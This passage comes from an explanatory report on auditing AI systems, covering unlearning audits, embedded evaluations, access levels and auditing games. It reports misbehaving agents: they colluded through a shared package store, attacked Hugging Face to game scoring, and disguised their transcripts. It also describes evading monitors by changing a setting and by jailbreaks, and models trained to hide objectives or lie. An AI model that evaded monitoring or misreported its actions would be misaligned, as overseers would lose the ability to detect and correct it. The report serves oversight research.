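and the same holds with the two models swapped. The retrained model here is one that a suitable reference procedure produces without the deleted data, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. If *δ* is zero and ε is 0.1, no test can give a result that is more than about 1.1 times as likely with one model as with the other. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which promises very little.

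To audit the unlearning method, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided some of the data into batches, trained a model on a random half of them, and used the method to unlearn that half. They then guessed from the model's output probabilities which batches it had been trained on. After perfect unlearning, the guesses would be no better than chance. The audit gives a lower bound on ε with 95 per cent confidence, and the bound rises as more of the guesses are correct.

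Two common heuristics had lower bounds between 79.5 and 86 for a small image classifier. For a small model trained on Shakespeare, the bounds ranged from 0.17 to about 16. For one certified method, which adds random noise during unlearning, the bound was close to zero at every setting.

One method's certificate assumes that the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, which isn't true of a neural network. Its lower bound on the image classifier reached 142.5. A regulator who accepted the certificate without checking its assumptions would have approved one of the methods that leaked the most in the study.

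The results for the two groups differ partly because the settings did. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 4,500 single-image batches for the heuristic methods on the image classifier but only six large ones for the certified method, because they needed larger batches to have any chance of detecting its leakage. With six batches and 100 runs, their formula gives a lower bound of only about 3.2 even if every guess is right, so that audit could not have produced a bound of 80. The certified method's near-zero result still counts in its favour, because the guesses were no better than chance.

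A low lower bound also does not establish that the true value is low. In a simpler problem where the theory is easier to check, a method certified at ε = 10 produced a measured bound of at most 2.5. Some certificates that passed the audit had an ε of 100,000, which guarantees nothing useful.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also had to repeat the training and unlearning many times, controlling which data went in. Doing this for a large language model would be prohibitively expensive, and it tests a method in general without showing that a company carried out a particular deletion.

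### Proving deletion to an outsider

Someone who asks for data to be deleted from a model usually sees only the model's outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a provider could make the outputs look right while leaving the internal representations unchanged. The paper proposes comparing activations before and after the claimed unlearning. The check measures which units are active for the deleted data, how far the activations have moved, whether each example's nearest neighbours have changed, and whether the example still fits with others of its kind.

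Any update to a model shifts its activations somewhat, so the check makes the same measurements on data the provider was supposed to keep. It accepts the claim only if at least two of the four differences are larger than random relabelling of the examples would produce. In tests on image classifiers, it was right 98.9 per cent of the time for deleting whole categories and 94.9 per cent for individual examples. But it assumes that the activations come from the model the provider actually uses. It also shows only that the model now represents the data differently, and the information may still be there.

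Tiwary and colleagues consider what evidence a provider could offer that it has unlearned data. For each text, they calculate the average fall in log-probability from the original model to the unlearned one. A much larger fall for the deleted data than for the rest is evidence of unlearning. On one benchmark, three of eleven unlearning methods left no clear difference between the two. None of the eleven met all four requirements, which were to provide this evidence, forget the deleted data, preserve the remaining knowledge, and avoid revealing to outsiders which data had been deleted.

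They address this by training the model further until the difference is large. This makes the deleted texts almost perfectly distinguishable, but because a provider can add such a signal on purpose, it proves only that the provider treated those texts differently. In the second stage of their method, the original model drafts the answers and the unlearned one acts as a filter. The model that learned from the deleted data therefore stays in use, which is probably not what the person who asked for deletion wanted.

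Even retraining from scratch wouldn't prove deletion to an outsider, who can't tell from the weights alone which documents the company left out. Authentic training records would help, but earlier work that Tiwary and colleagues cite found that a provider can forge a history of training steps by reordering the data. An outsider would therefore need trustworthy evidence about the company's data and training runs.

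### Standards for interpretability evidence

If a regulator and a company each hire an interpretability expert, the two experts may explain the same model differently. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network produced the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods had made the results impossible to compare. Even choosing between two reasonable ways of scoring an output can change which components appear most important.

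Lan and colleagues object that the field has no widely enforced standards for checking such work, and they collect some known problems with each method:

| Method | Common problem | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | The information is present but has no effect on the output | Change the activations and see whether the output changes |
| Swapping activations between two inputs | The result depends on the inputs chosen | Repeat with several kinds of input |
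| Sparse features | A feature fails to activate for some examples of its concept | Measure how many examples it misses |
| Steering | The effect weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Test on varied benchmarks |

They propose an open platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. They compare this with the reporting rules that biologists adopted for gene-expression experiments. But they say that nobody should trust such a system until people have tested it in practice, and that passing a checklist wouldn't prove a study right. A regulator can't yet cite these guidelines as a standard.

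Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, offer a scale for grading methods, with five tiers that demand progressively stronger evidence:

1. The model is accurate, the interpretation describes it faithfully, and the result is useful for the task.
2. Independent experts can review the results efficiently, with safeguards against being persuaded by a plausible story.
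3. The results are stable, and different groups of people understand them in the same way.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks and recovers the right answer where researchers already know it.
5. Predictions based on the interpretation succeed in new experiments.

Their leading example is a method for finding interactions between genes. In a study of heart disease, biologists judged the method's suggestions without knowing which it had ranked highly and which were middling or random. Yoo's swapped evidence packages served much the same purpose as this blind comparison. Sanchez and Yu's scale grew out of work on the gene method, so the method's high scores on it aren't surprising. The method also interprets decision trees, which are far easier to read than a language model.

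By these criteria, the feature atlas is a good start. Wu and Che knew the right answer in advance and tested causes by intervening. But they planted only three objectives in two models, and no one searched for the objectives blind.

The objection about standards is stronger against explanations of how a model works than against observable results. If a model outputs a supposedly deleted biography after brief training on unrelated text, a court can conclude that the deletion failed without accepting any theory of features or circuits.

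### What a regulator could rely on now

Internal tools can already provide evidence that a company's claim to have removed information from a model is false. A regulator could require the company to let an auditor fine-tune a copy of the model and measure how much of the information remains in its activations. If either test finds the supposedly deleted information, the company should have to explain why. The regulator shouldn't certify deletion just because both tests find nothing.

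Certified unlearning provides stronger evidence that data's influence has been removed, but only for models small or simple enough to satisfy the proof's assumptions. The company would need to show that the system it trained meets those assumptions, and to state ε and δ, because a certificate with a large ε gives no more assurance than a heuristic.

Feature atlases and attribution to weights are better suited to deciding what to investigate. If an auditor finds a "women's sport" feature that lowers scores in the hiring tool, the next step is to submit matched CVs and measure the effect. The finding against the company can then rest on the CV results, even if experts still disagree about the feature.

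Steering could serve as a temporary measure while a developer prepares a repair, if someone can confirm that it is running in the product people use. For a permanent repair, a regulator would do better to specify the result than to prescribe an edit to the weights. The developer could choose the method, and an auditor would then retest the whole model, including by fine-tuning a copy. None of these methods can yet assure a regulator that a large language model can no longer do something dangerous, so a regulator that needs this assurance would be safer ordering the developer to restrict access to the model.

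## The case for access to the company as well as the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, search it for hidden abilities and test whether knowledge the developer tried to remove is really gone. But the weights don't show what the developer lets the model do inside the company, who monitors it, or how staff respond to warnings. Developers now use their most capable models to write code, run experiments and help train other models. Some evaluators therefore argue that the most serious risks arise before release, and that an auditor has to examine how the company trains, uses and monitors its models.

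Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system by one of its parts. A model might behave perfectly in every test, but if the company guards its weights poorly, a criminal could copy them and fine-tune the good behaviour away. An auditor would find that weakness by testing the company's security, not by studying the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a known flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. Outside researchers reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates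 AI models.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the scoring program worked. They had already figured out the data they needed, but they believed the program would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

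Several causes of the attack lay outside the models. The package store didn't keep its users apart, some tasks couldn't be solved, and the monitoring had a gap. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal traffic escapes monitoring. Yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning didn't run on these tests, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Nobody could have found that gap by examining the weights or prompting the models.

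The models mattered too. One was an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and a less persistent model might never have found the message board. To explain the attack fully, an investigator would need to study the models, their training and the test environment together.

### Why the final version comes too late

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues from this incident that outsiders have been testing the wrong thing. Until recently, they usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough:

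- A model may do its worst damage inside the company long before release, for instance by running copies of itself without permission or by corrupting the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model.
- A model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

Training can also hide evidence that a model is deceptive. Charnock and colleagues describe how a tendency to deceive may grow during training and then stop showing because the model has learned to express its reasoning innocuously. An evaluator who tests only the last version would see nothing wrong, but one who tests versions saved during training could see the tendency grow and then disappear from view.

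Some faults are easiest to find in the training records. Anthropic reported that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on a model's written reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, and overseers then can't rely on that reasoning to spot misbehaviour. An auditor who could read the reward settings could find the error directly, while one who could only question the finished model could at best notice its effects.

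Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns the argument into four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the means of aligning or controlling it or its successors:

1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
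4. If the model's reasoning turned subversive, someone would detect it.

An outsider with a good interface to the model could check much of the second claim. Checking the first requires training data and earlier versions of the model, checking the third requires logs of internal use, and checking the fourth requires access to the company's monitors. The first three are negative claims, so confirming any of them means ruling out rare failures, which is difficult. An evaluator inside the company can look in more places, but finding no failures still wouldn't prove these claims.

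Apollo's argument is persuasive when applied to developers whose models work on internal systems with few restrictions. It gives a regulator no reason to demand the same access to a company that makes a CV-screening tool. Tests of the final version are still useful, because that is the version the public will use.

### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with the kind of access to systems, staff and documents that an employee has. Charnock and colleagues argue for such assessments in a September 2026 paper published by the research organisation GovAI.

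METR had carried out the first one that March. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The system monitored work that it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could change a single setting to make its work appear to come from somewhere else, and the monitors would then ignore it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent can start. Simple jailbreaks worked on the monitors too, even after a warning about the attack.

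Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to combine evidence from a company's systems, staff and documents. Suppose a company claims in a policy document that it monitors every agent, but an engineer mentions that her team's agents run through an older tool. The evaluator can start a harmless agent in that tool and see whether the monitors detect it. The evaluator wouldn't have known to check the tool from the policy alone, and the company could dispute the engineer's remark if there were no other evidence for it.

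The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any part of how the company manages risk | At least the monitoring of agents, the restrictions on them, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intend |
| How to gather evidence | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of an employee who does similar work |
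| How long to stay | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When to investigate | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with a closer look after serious incidents and major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, before the work starts |
| What to publish | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
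| Whom to alert | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board, and in time a government body |

They prefer a continuous presence because monitoring systems, permissions and models change all the time, so a finding can go out of date soon after the evaluator leaves. An evaluator who stays can also check whether a repair still works months later.

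Other industries have long had resident inspectors. US meat plants can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Those inspectors work for the government, and the company can't remove them. But evaluators embedded at AI companies have so far been there by invitation, which the company can withdraw.

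### Two ladders

Two papers from January 2026 offer scales for describing an assessment. The access levels (AL) in Charnock and colleagues' *Expanding External Access* describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AAL) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The last column of the table gives examples of what an auditor could conclude at each level.

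| Level | What the auditor has | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | The model has a dangerous ability, or the prompts tried so far didn't reveal one |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | The same, but after tests aimed at gaps in the developer's own work |
| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | The model probably lacks the ability, since even fine-tuning didn't bring it out |
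| AAL-1 | A few weeks with one system, relying mostly on the company's statements | The system met the criteria at the time, if those statements are true |
| AAL-2 | More non-public evidence, covering the company as well as the system | The company's practices also met the criteria, and less of this rests on its word |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Little depends on the company's word, though deception remains possible |
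| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose deception | The company didn't mislead the auditor about anything important |

Charnock and colleagues think that AL1 may be enough for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a dramatic one or for a release that depends on the result. They match the three levels to wording in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

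A high level on one scale doesn't guarantee a high level on the other. An evaluator with access to all of a model's weights (AL3) could still provide only AAL-1 if the company's word is the only evidence of how staff use the model. An auditor who wants to know whether staff respond to alarms in time needs the alarm records and some interviews, but may not need access to the model. Regulators who require only "deep access" could therefore get a thorough study of the model and learn almost nothing about the company.

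### Audit trails

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, so somebody has to notice when that happens. An audit trail can help because it records, as events happen, what changed in a model or the systems around it, when and why, which tests were run beforehand and who approved the change.

Suppose a developer's monitors raise too many false alarms, so on 3 March an engineer narrows the rule that triggers them. A week later, an agent deletes a safety team's data without setting off an alarm. The model's weights and its answers to any prompt are the same as in February. However, the trail shows the new rule and the name of the manager who approved it, and that the test results are missing. An auditor can then run February's rule on the agent's log to see whether it would have caught the deletion. The trail also identifies someone who,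 in Bovens's terms, can be asked to explain the decision.

According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it occasionally updates its monitoring filters without measuring how many real problems the new version would miss.

A company could rewrite its audit trail after an accident. To guard against this, it could give an outsider a cryptographic commitment to each day's entries, a technique Kroll and colleagues proposed for secret decision rules. But the commitment wouldn't reveal events the company never recorded or entries that were false when written.

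In the Hugging Face incident, some agents learned to disguise their actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found such disguises in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. Around 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing from the records because of computer resets and runs that ended early. Investigators therefore need to compare these records with evidence that the agents couldn't alter, such as network logs kept on another machine.

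### Outside inquiries and reviews

After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned to stay at OpenAI for two days but stayed for six, because the company asked them back twice to clarify questions and supply more data. Their report addresses seven agreed questions on topics such as the order of events, how the agents worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their transcripts. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, too much text for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

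The terms of the investigation excluded earlier incidents that occurred during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly.

That last restriction limited what the investigators could say about causes. With access to the model, they could have rerun an agent 50 times from just before it joined the attack and counted how often it joined. Merrill and Srivastava used this kind of test to find where models commit to deception. With only the transcripts, the investigators could read an agent's stated reasons but couldn't measure how much any one of them affected what it did.

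METR has asked for fuller investigations in future cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. The six-day inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but a regulator can't determine from it whether the problem is fixed.

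METR has also compared developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire about their models' abilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that the answers contained information missing from public documents, and that METR could publish without the companies' approval. METR found, for instance, that developers differ in how thoroughly they track internal computing use. That matters because an agent that obtained computing power unnoticed could keep running without permission. But the published report leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where evidence is missing.

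OpenAI reports that it has also worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will check its four claims about subversion. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
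- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study the insides of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also agreed in principle to test the company's monitoring again.
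- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task.

The agreements provide more than outsiders usually get. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, to models' unedited reasoning, and to transcripts from earlier training runs. But Transluce says this is "not comparable" to an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

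Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same comparison in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

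Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall well short of the September promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them instead as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord. The pilots cover two of GovAI's three recommended priority areas, monitoring and alignment, but they are temporary and access isn't the default. Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December, so nobody can yet judge the programme by its findings.

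### Capture, cost and dependence

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months may start to see problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and imposing a waiting period before they can join the developer or a rival. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. But rotation reduces one of the main benefits of a long stay, familiarity with the company's systems, because each newcomer has to learn them from scratch.

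An auditor's independence can be in doubt even before the audit begins. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Research that helps OpenAI debug its training may be valuable, but outsiders should give it less weight as an independent check.

Embedded assessments are also expensive. METR estimates that the Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The developer also has to vet the evaluators, supervise them and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues reply that standard contracts and a dedicated contact can reduce the burden, and that accidents cost more than assessments. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident caused it "great cost and delays to frontier research". The comparison favours assessment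 only if evaluators prevent incidents. METR's discoveries at Anthropic suggest that evaluators can at least find the weaknesses that lead to incidents.

The shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome. Apollo Research's pilot will take 24 person-months to examine four claims at one company. Keeping a team of that size, six specialists, permanently at each of five developers would require 30 people, before any rotation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the field of outside assessors is still fairly new and can't replace a company's internal safety work. Apollo accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but argues that detecting deception takes different skills, which a specialist organisation can develop once and apply at many companies. This works only if outside assessment becomes normal and isn't left to one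 cooperative developer.

The most troubling objection is that voluntary evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it explains in a footnote to its report that its work relies on good relations with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone next time, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the pressure would affect any evaluator who needs another invitation.

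Developers can also choose when to invite scrutiny, and may do so when they expect a good result. Charnock and colleagues mainly propose agreeing access rights in advance, keeping evaluators at the company continuously and letting them take serious concerns to the board. These measures help against a manager who wants to suppress a finding, but they help less if the board agrees with the manager or the company ends the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

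### Internal levers in a company audit

Most supporters of company access want it in addition to access to the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues include model internals in the evidence auditors should be able to see. In May 2026, Apollo Research asked for white-box access because models increasingly recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators studying alignment may need white-box access to versions of the model saved during training.

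Company access also makes some internal methods usable. An embedded evaluator could ask for the earlier model version that Arora and colleagues' method requires and the training data that influence functions require. The training records could also show which versions are worth comparing.

For other questions, one kind of access cannot replace the other. METR could not have learned by probing a model's activations that changing one setting switched off Anthropic's monitoring. If a model's weights contain a hidden trigger that nobody at the company knows about, interviews would not reveal it.

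The argument for company access does little to support the demand that overseers edit a model themselves. Embedded evaluators correct faults by reporting them to someone who can act. When METR told Anthropic that Anthropic's monitors were missing the work of subagents, the company fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. METR's public account describes no formal procedure for taking the matter further if Anthropic had refused. Changing the weights wouldn't have helped, because the bug wasn't in them.

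## How much better auditors do with deeper access

Internal access makes a company's secrets harder to protect and takes auditors time, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how much it improves audits. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving auditors the same task with different levels of access and comparing how often they get it right.

### Trading access against queries

A company that refuses to show an auditor its model's activations might agree to answer ten times as many queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, set out to measure whether that would be a fair exchange. They replace the human auditor with a probe, here a small neural network that they train to perform the audit, and vary three things:

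- **Access, *ℓ*.** At the lowest level the probe sees only the model's answer. Next come the raw scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data, *n*.** This is the number of queries or transcripts the probe can use.
- **Compute, *p*.** This is the number of parameters in the probe.

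For each combination, they train probes of several designs, test them on examples they haven't seen, and keep the best score, *P*(*ℓ*, *n*, *p*). A level curve joins all the combinations with the same score, as a contour line on a map joins points at the same height. Suppose a probe scores 0.90 with 1,000 queries and access to no hidden layers, and also with 100 queries and access to one hidden layer. Both points lie on the same curve, so access to the layer replaces 900 queries at that score. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, deeper access doesn't improve the score.

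A cleverer method might do better with the same resources, so *P* is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. The published contour maps, though, plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which slightly inflates the scores. Drawing the curves also requires full access to the models and knowledge of the right answers, so a regulator negotiating over a closed model would have to rely on curves from experiments on other models.

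### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks use small artificial classifiers with five inputs each, trained on randomly generated data.

In the first task, the probe estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. It receives 4 to 100 queries and their answers. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

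That makes sense, because the gap is the difference between the two groups' average outputs, which an auditor could estimate without a probe. With 50 queries from each group and selection rates near one half, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, and four times as many queries would halve it.

In the second task, the developer cheats. When the auditor submits an input, the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different one. The developer chooses a similar input that gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence. A bank might do this to make its model appear to approve applicants it actually rejects.

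A probe that saw only the answers had an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. On average, adding the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05, bringing it to roughly 0.69. The first layer probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. Extra queries made little difference beyond about 100 per model.

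Internal access is decisive in this experiment, but the setup assumes that a developer who falsifies answers will hand over genuine activations from the substituted run. Goyal and colleagues expect consistent activations across several layers to be harder to fake than one answer, though they didn't test whether a developer could do it. An auditor could avoid the problem by running the model directly or by relying on a zero-knowledge proof of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe.

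### Probes for lying

Goyal and colleagues' third task uses four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, a public collection, and show someone asking a model whether a statement is true. Some of the models had instructions to deceive, which were hidden from the probe. A reply counts as a lie if a model with those instructions gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise classifies correctly.

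Giving the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With access to one layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

These results support asking for activations, but not necessarily for weights. A developer could supply one layer's activations through an interface, which is grey-box access. How much activations help depends on the model. Probes using only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.08. On a model from the French company Mistral, they scored 0.78, and full access added 0.21. The Mistral model was the only one where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

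The comparison is unfair to outside testing in one respect, because the text-only probe received only a compressed count of the words in each question and reply and could not look up whether the statement was true. A human auditor with an encyclopedia could catch many of these lies from the reply alone. Probes of the model's internals would be most valuable for lies that nobody can check, such as a false account of the model's own aims.

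Those are also the lies for which an auditor has the fewest labelled examples, so the probe must work on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on. Goyal and colleagues tried three:

- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose;
- giving such a user a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions;
- claiming the opposite of the model's established description of itself.

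With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. An AUROC of 0.67 means that, given one lie and one honest reply, a probe identifies the lie about two times in three. On the changed answers, probes for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

Training on more transcripts often made these scores slightly worse, as did adding hidden layers in the case of the changed answers. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive, and not every lie follows such an instruction. A company could truthfully report a score of 0.99 for a lie detector that would be useless against the lies its customers encounter.

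### A hidden objective

A probe is built to detect something specific, but a human auditor often doesn't know what to look for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a secret fault and another group tries to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, and to hide that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

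The result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks, because the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data. Training data is outside-the-box access, and a team might discover an objective by searching the training documents for anything odd, without looking at the model's activations. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some teams with only the weights and others with only the data. They would also need more than one team with neither, since a single team can fail for many reasons.

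Later experiments help a little in separating the effect of the internals from that of the training data, because they vary access to the internals and give no auditor the data. If internal tools help auditors little in those experiments, the data may have mattered more in the original game.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as auditors so that each game could be repeated many times. The team built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained further not to confess to it.

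The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After a limited investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each set-up 16 times on every target. The table shows some of the overall results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
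|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Helper model has the target write the user's side of conversations | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Helper model supplies the opening words of the target's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all black-box, but they worked only with the helper. When the auditor had to use the same techniques without the helper, it succeeded 34.5 to 35.0 per cent of the time, no better than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text continuation, the auditor never tried it.

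White-box tools helped with some models. On the group that was easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. One model in that group was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It found it in 15 attempts with each of two black-box tools.

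Steering the target towards honesty made the audits worse because the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on them. Sometimes the auditor was given the right clue but missed it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human specialist might have followed the clue, so a tool's poor results when used by a small AI model don't prove that the tool is useless.

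How Sheshadri and colleagues trained the target mattered as much as the tool. Targets that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. Text continuation, which can draw out writing like those documents, succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group. That result fits the suspicion that training data is much of what an auditor needs. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

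The successful black-box tools also need privileges that a public chat window doesn't normally give, such as choosing the first words of the model's reply. A regulator who reads that black-box tools performed best and then gives auditors only the access customers have would leave them unable to use those tools.

### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reached similar results with simpler secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model tailored its advice to a user's gender, one followed a coded instruction, and one gave hints about a secret word. The best black-box methods, which made the model continue from a prepared opening, uncovered the gender and the coded instruction more than 90 per cent of the time. In those two settings, internal tools also did better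 than simply reading the reply, but by a smaller margin. When asked directly about the secret word, the model revealed little under any method.

Reading a model's internals can fail, according to Cywiński and colleagues, because a model may not need to use the secret when it refuses to answer, so the secret may be absent from its activations at that moment. Reading the activations works better while the model is doing something that requires the secret, such as giving a hint.

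An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for the internal tools on the secret word. The researchers had trained that model on a narrow set of examples, which left the secret unusually prominent in its activations. When they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, most of the advantage disappeared.

Artificial faults can also make outside testing look too easy, because the results depend heavily on how openly the test models behave. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent with black-box tools did better on models that stated their planted bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

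### When a model's explanations are false

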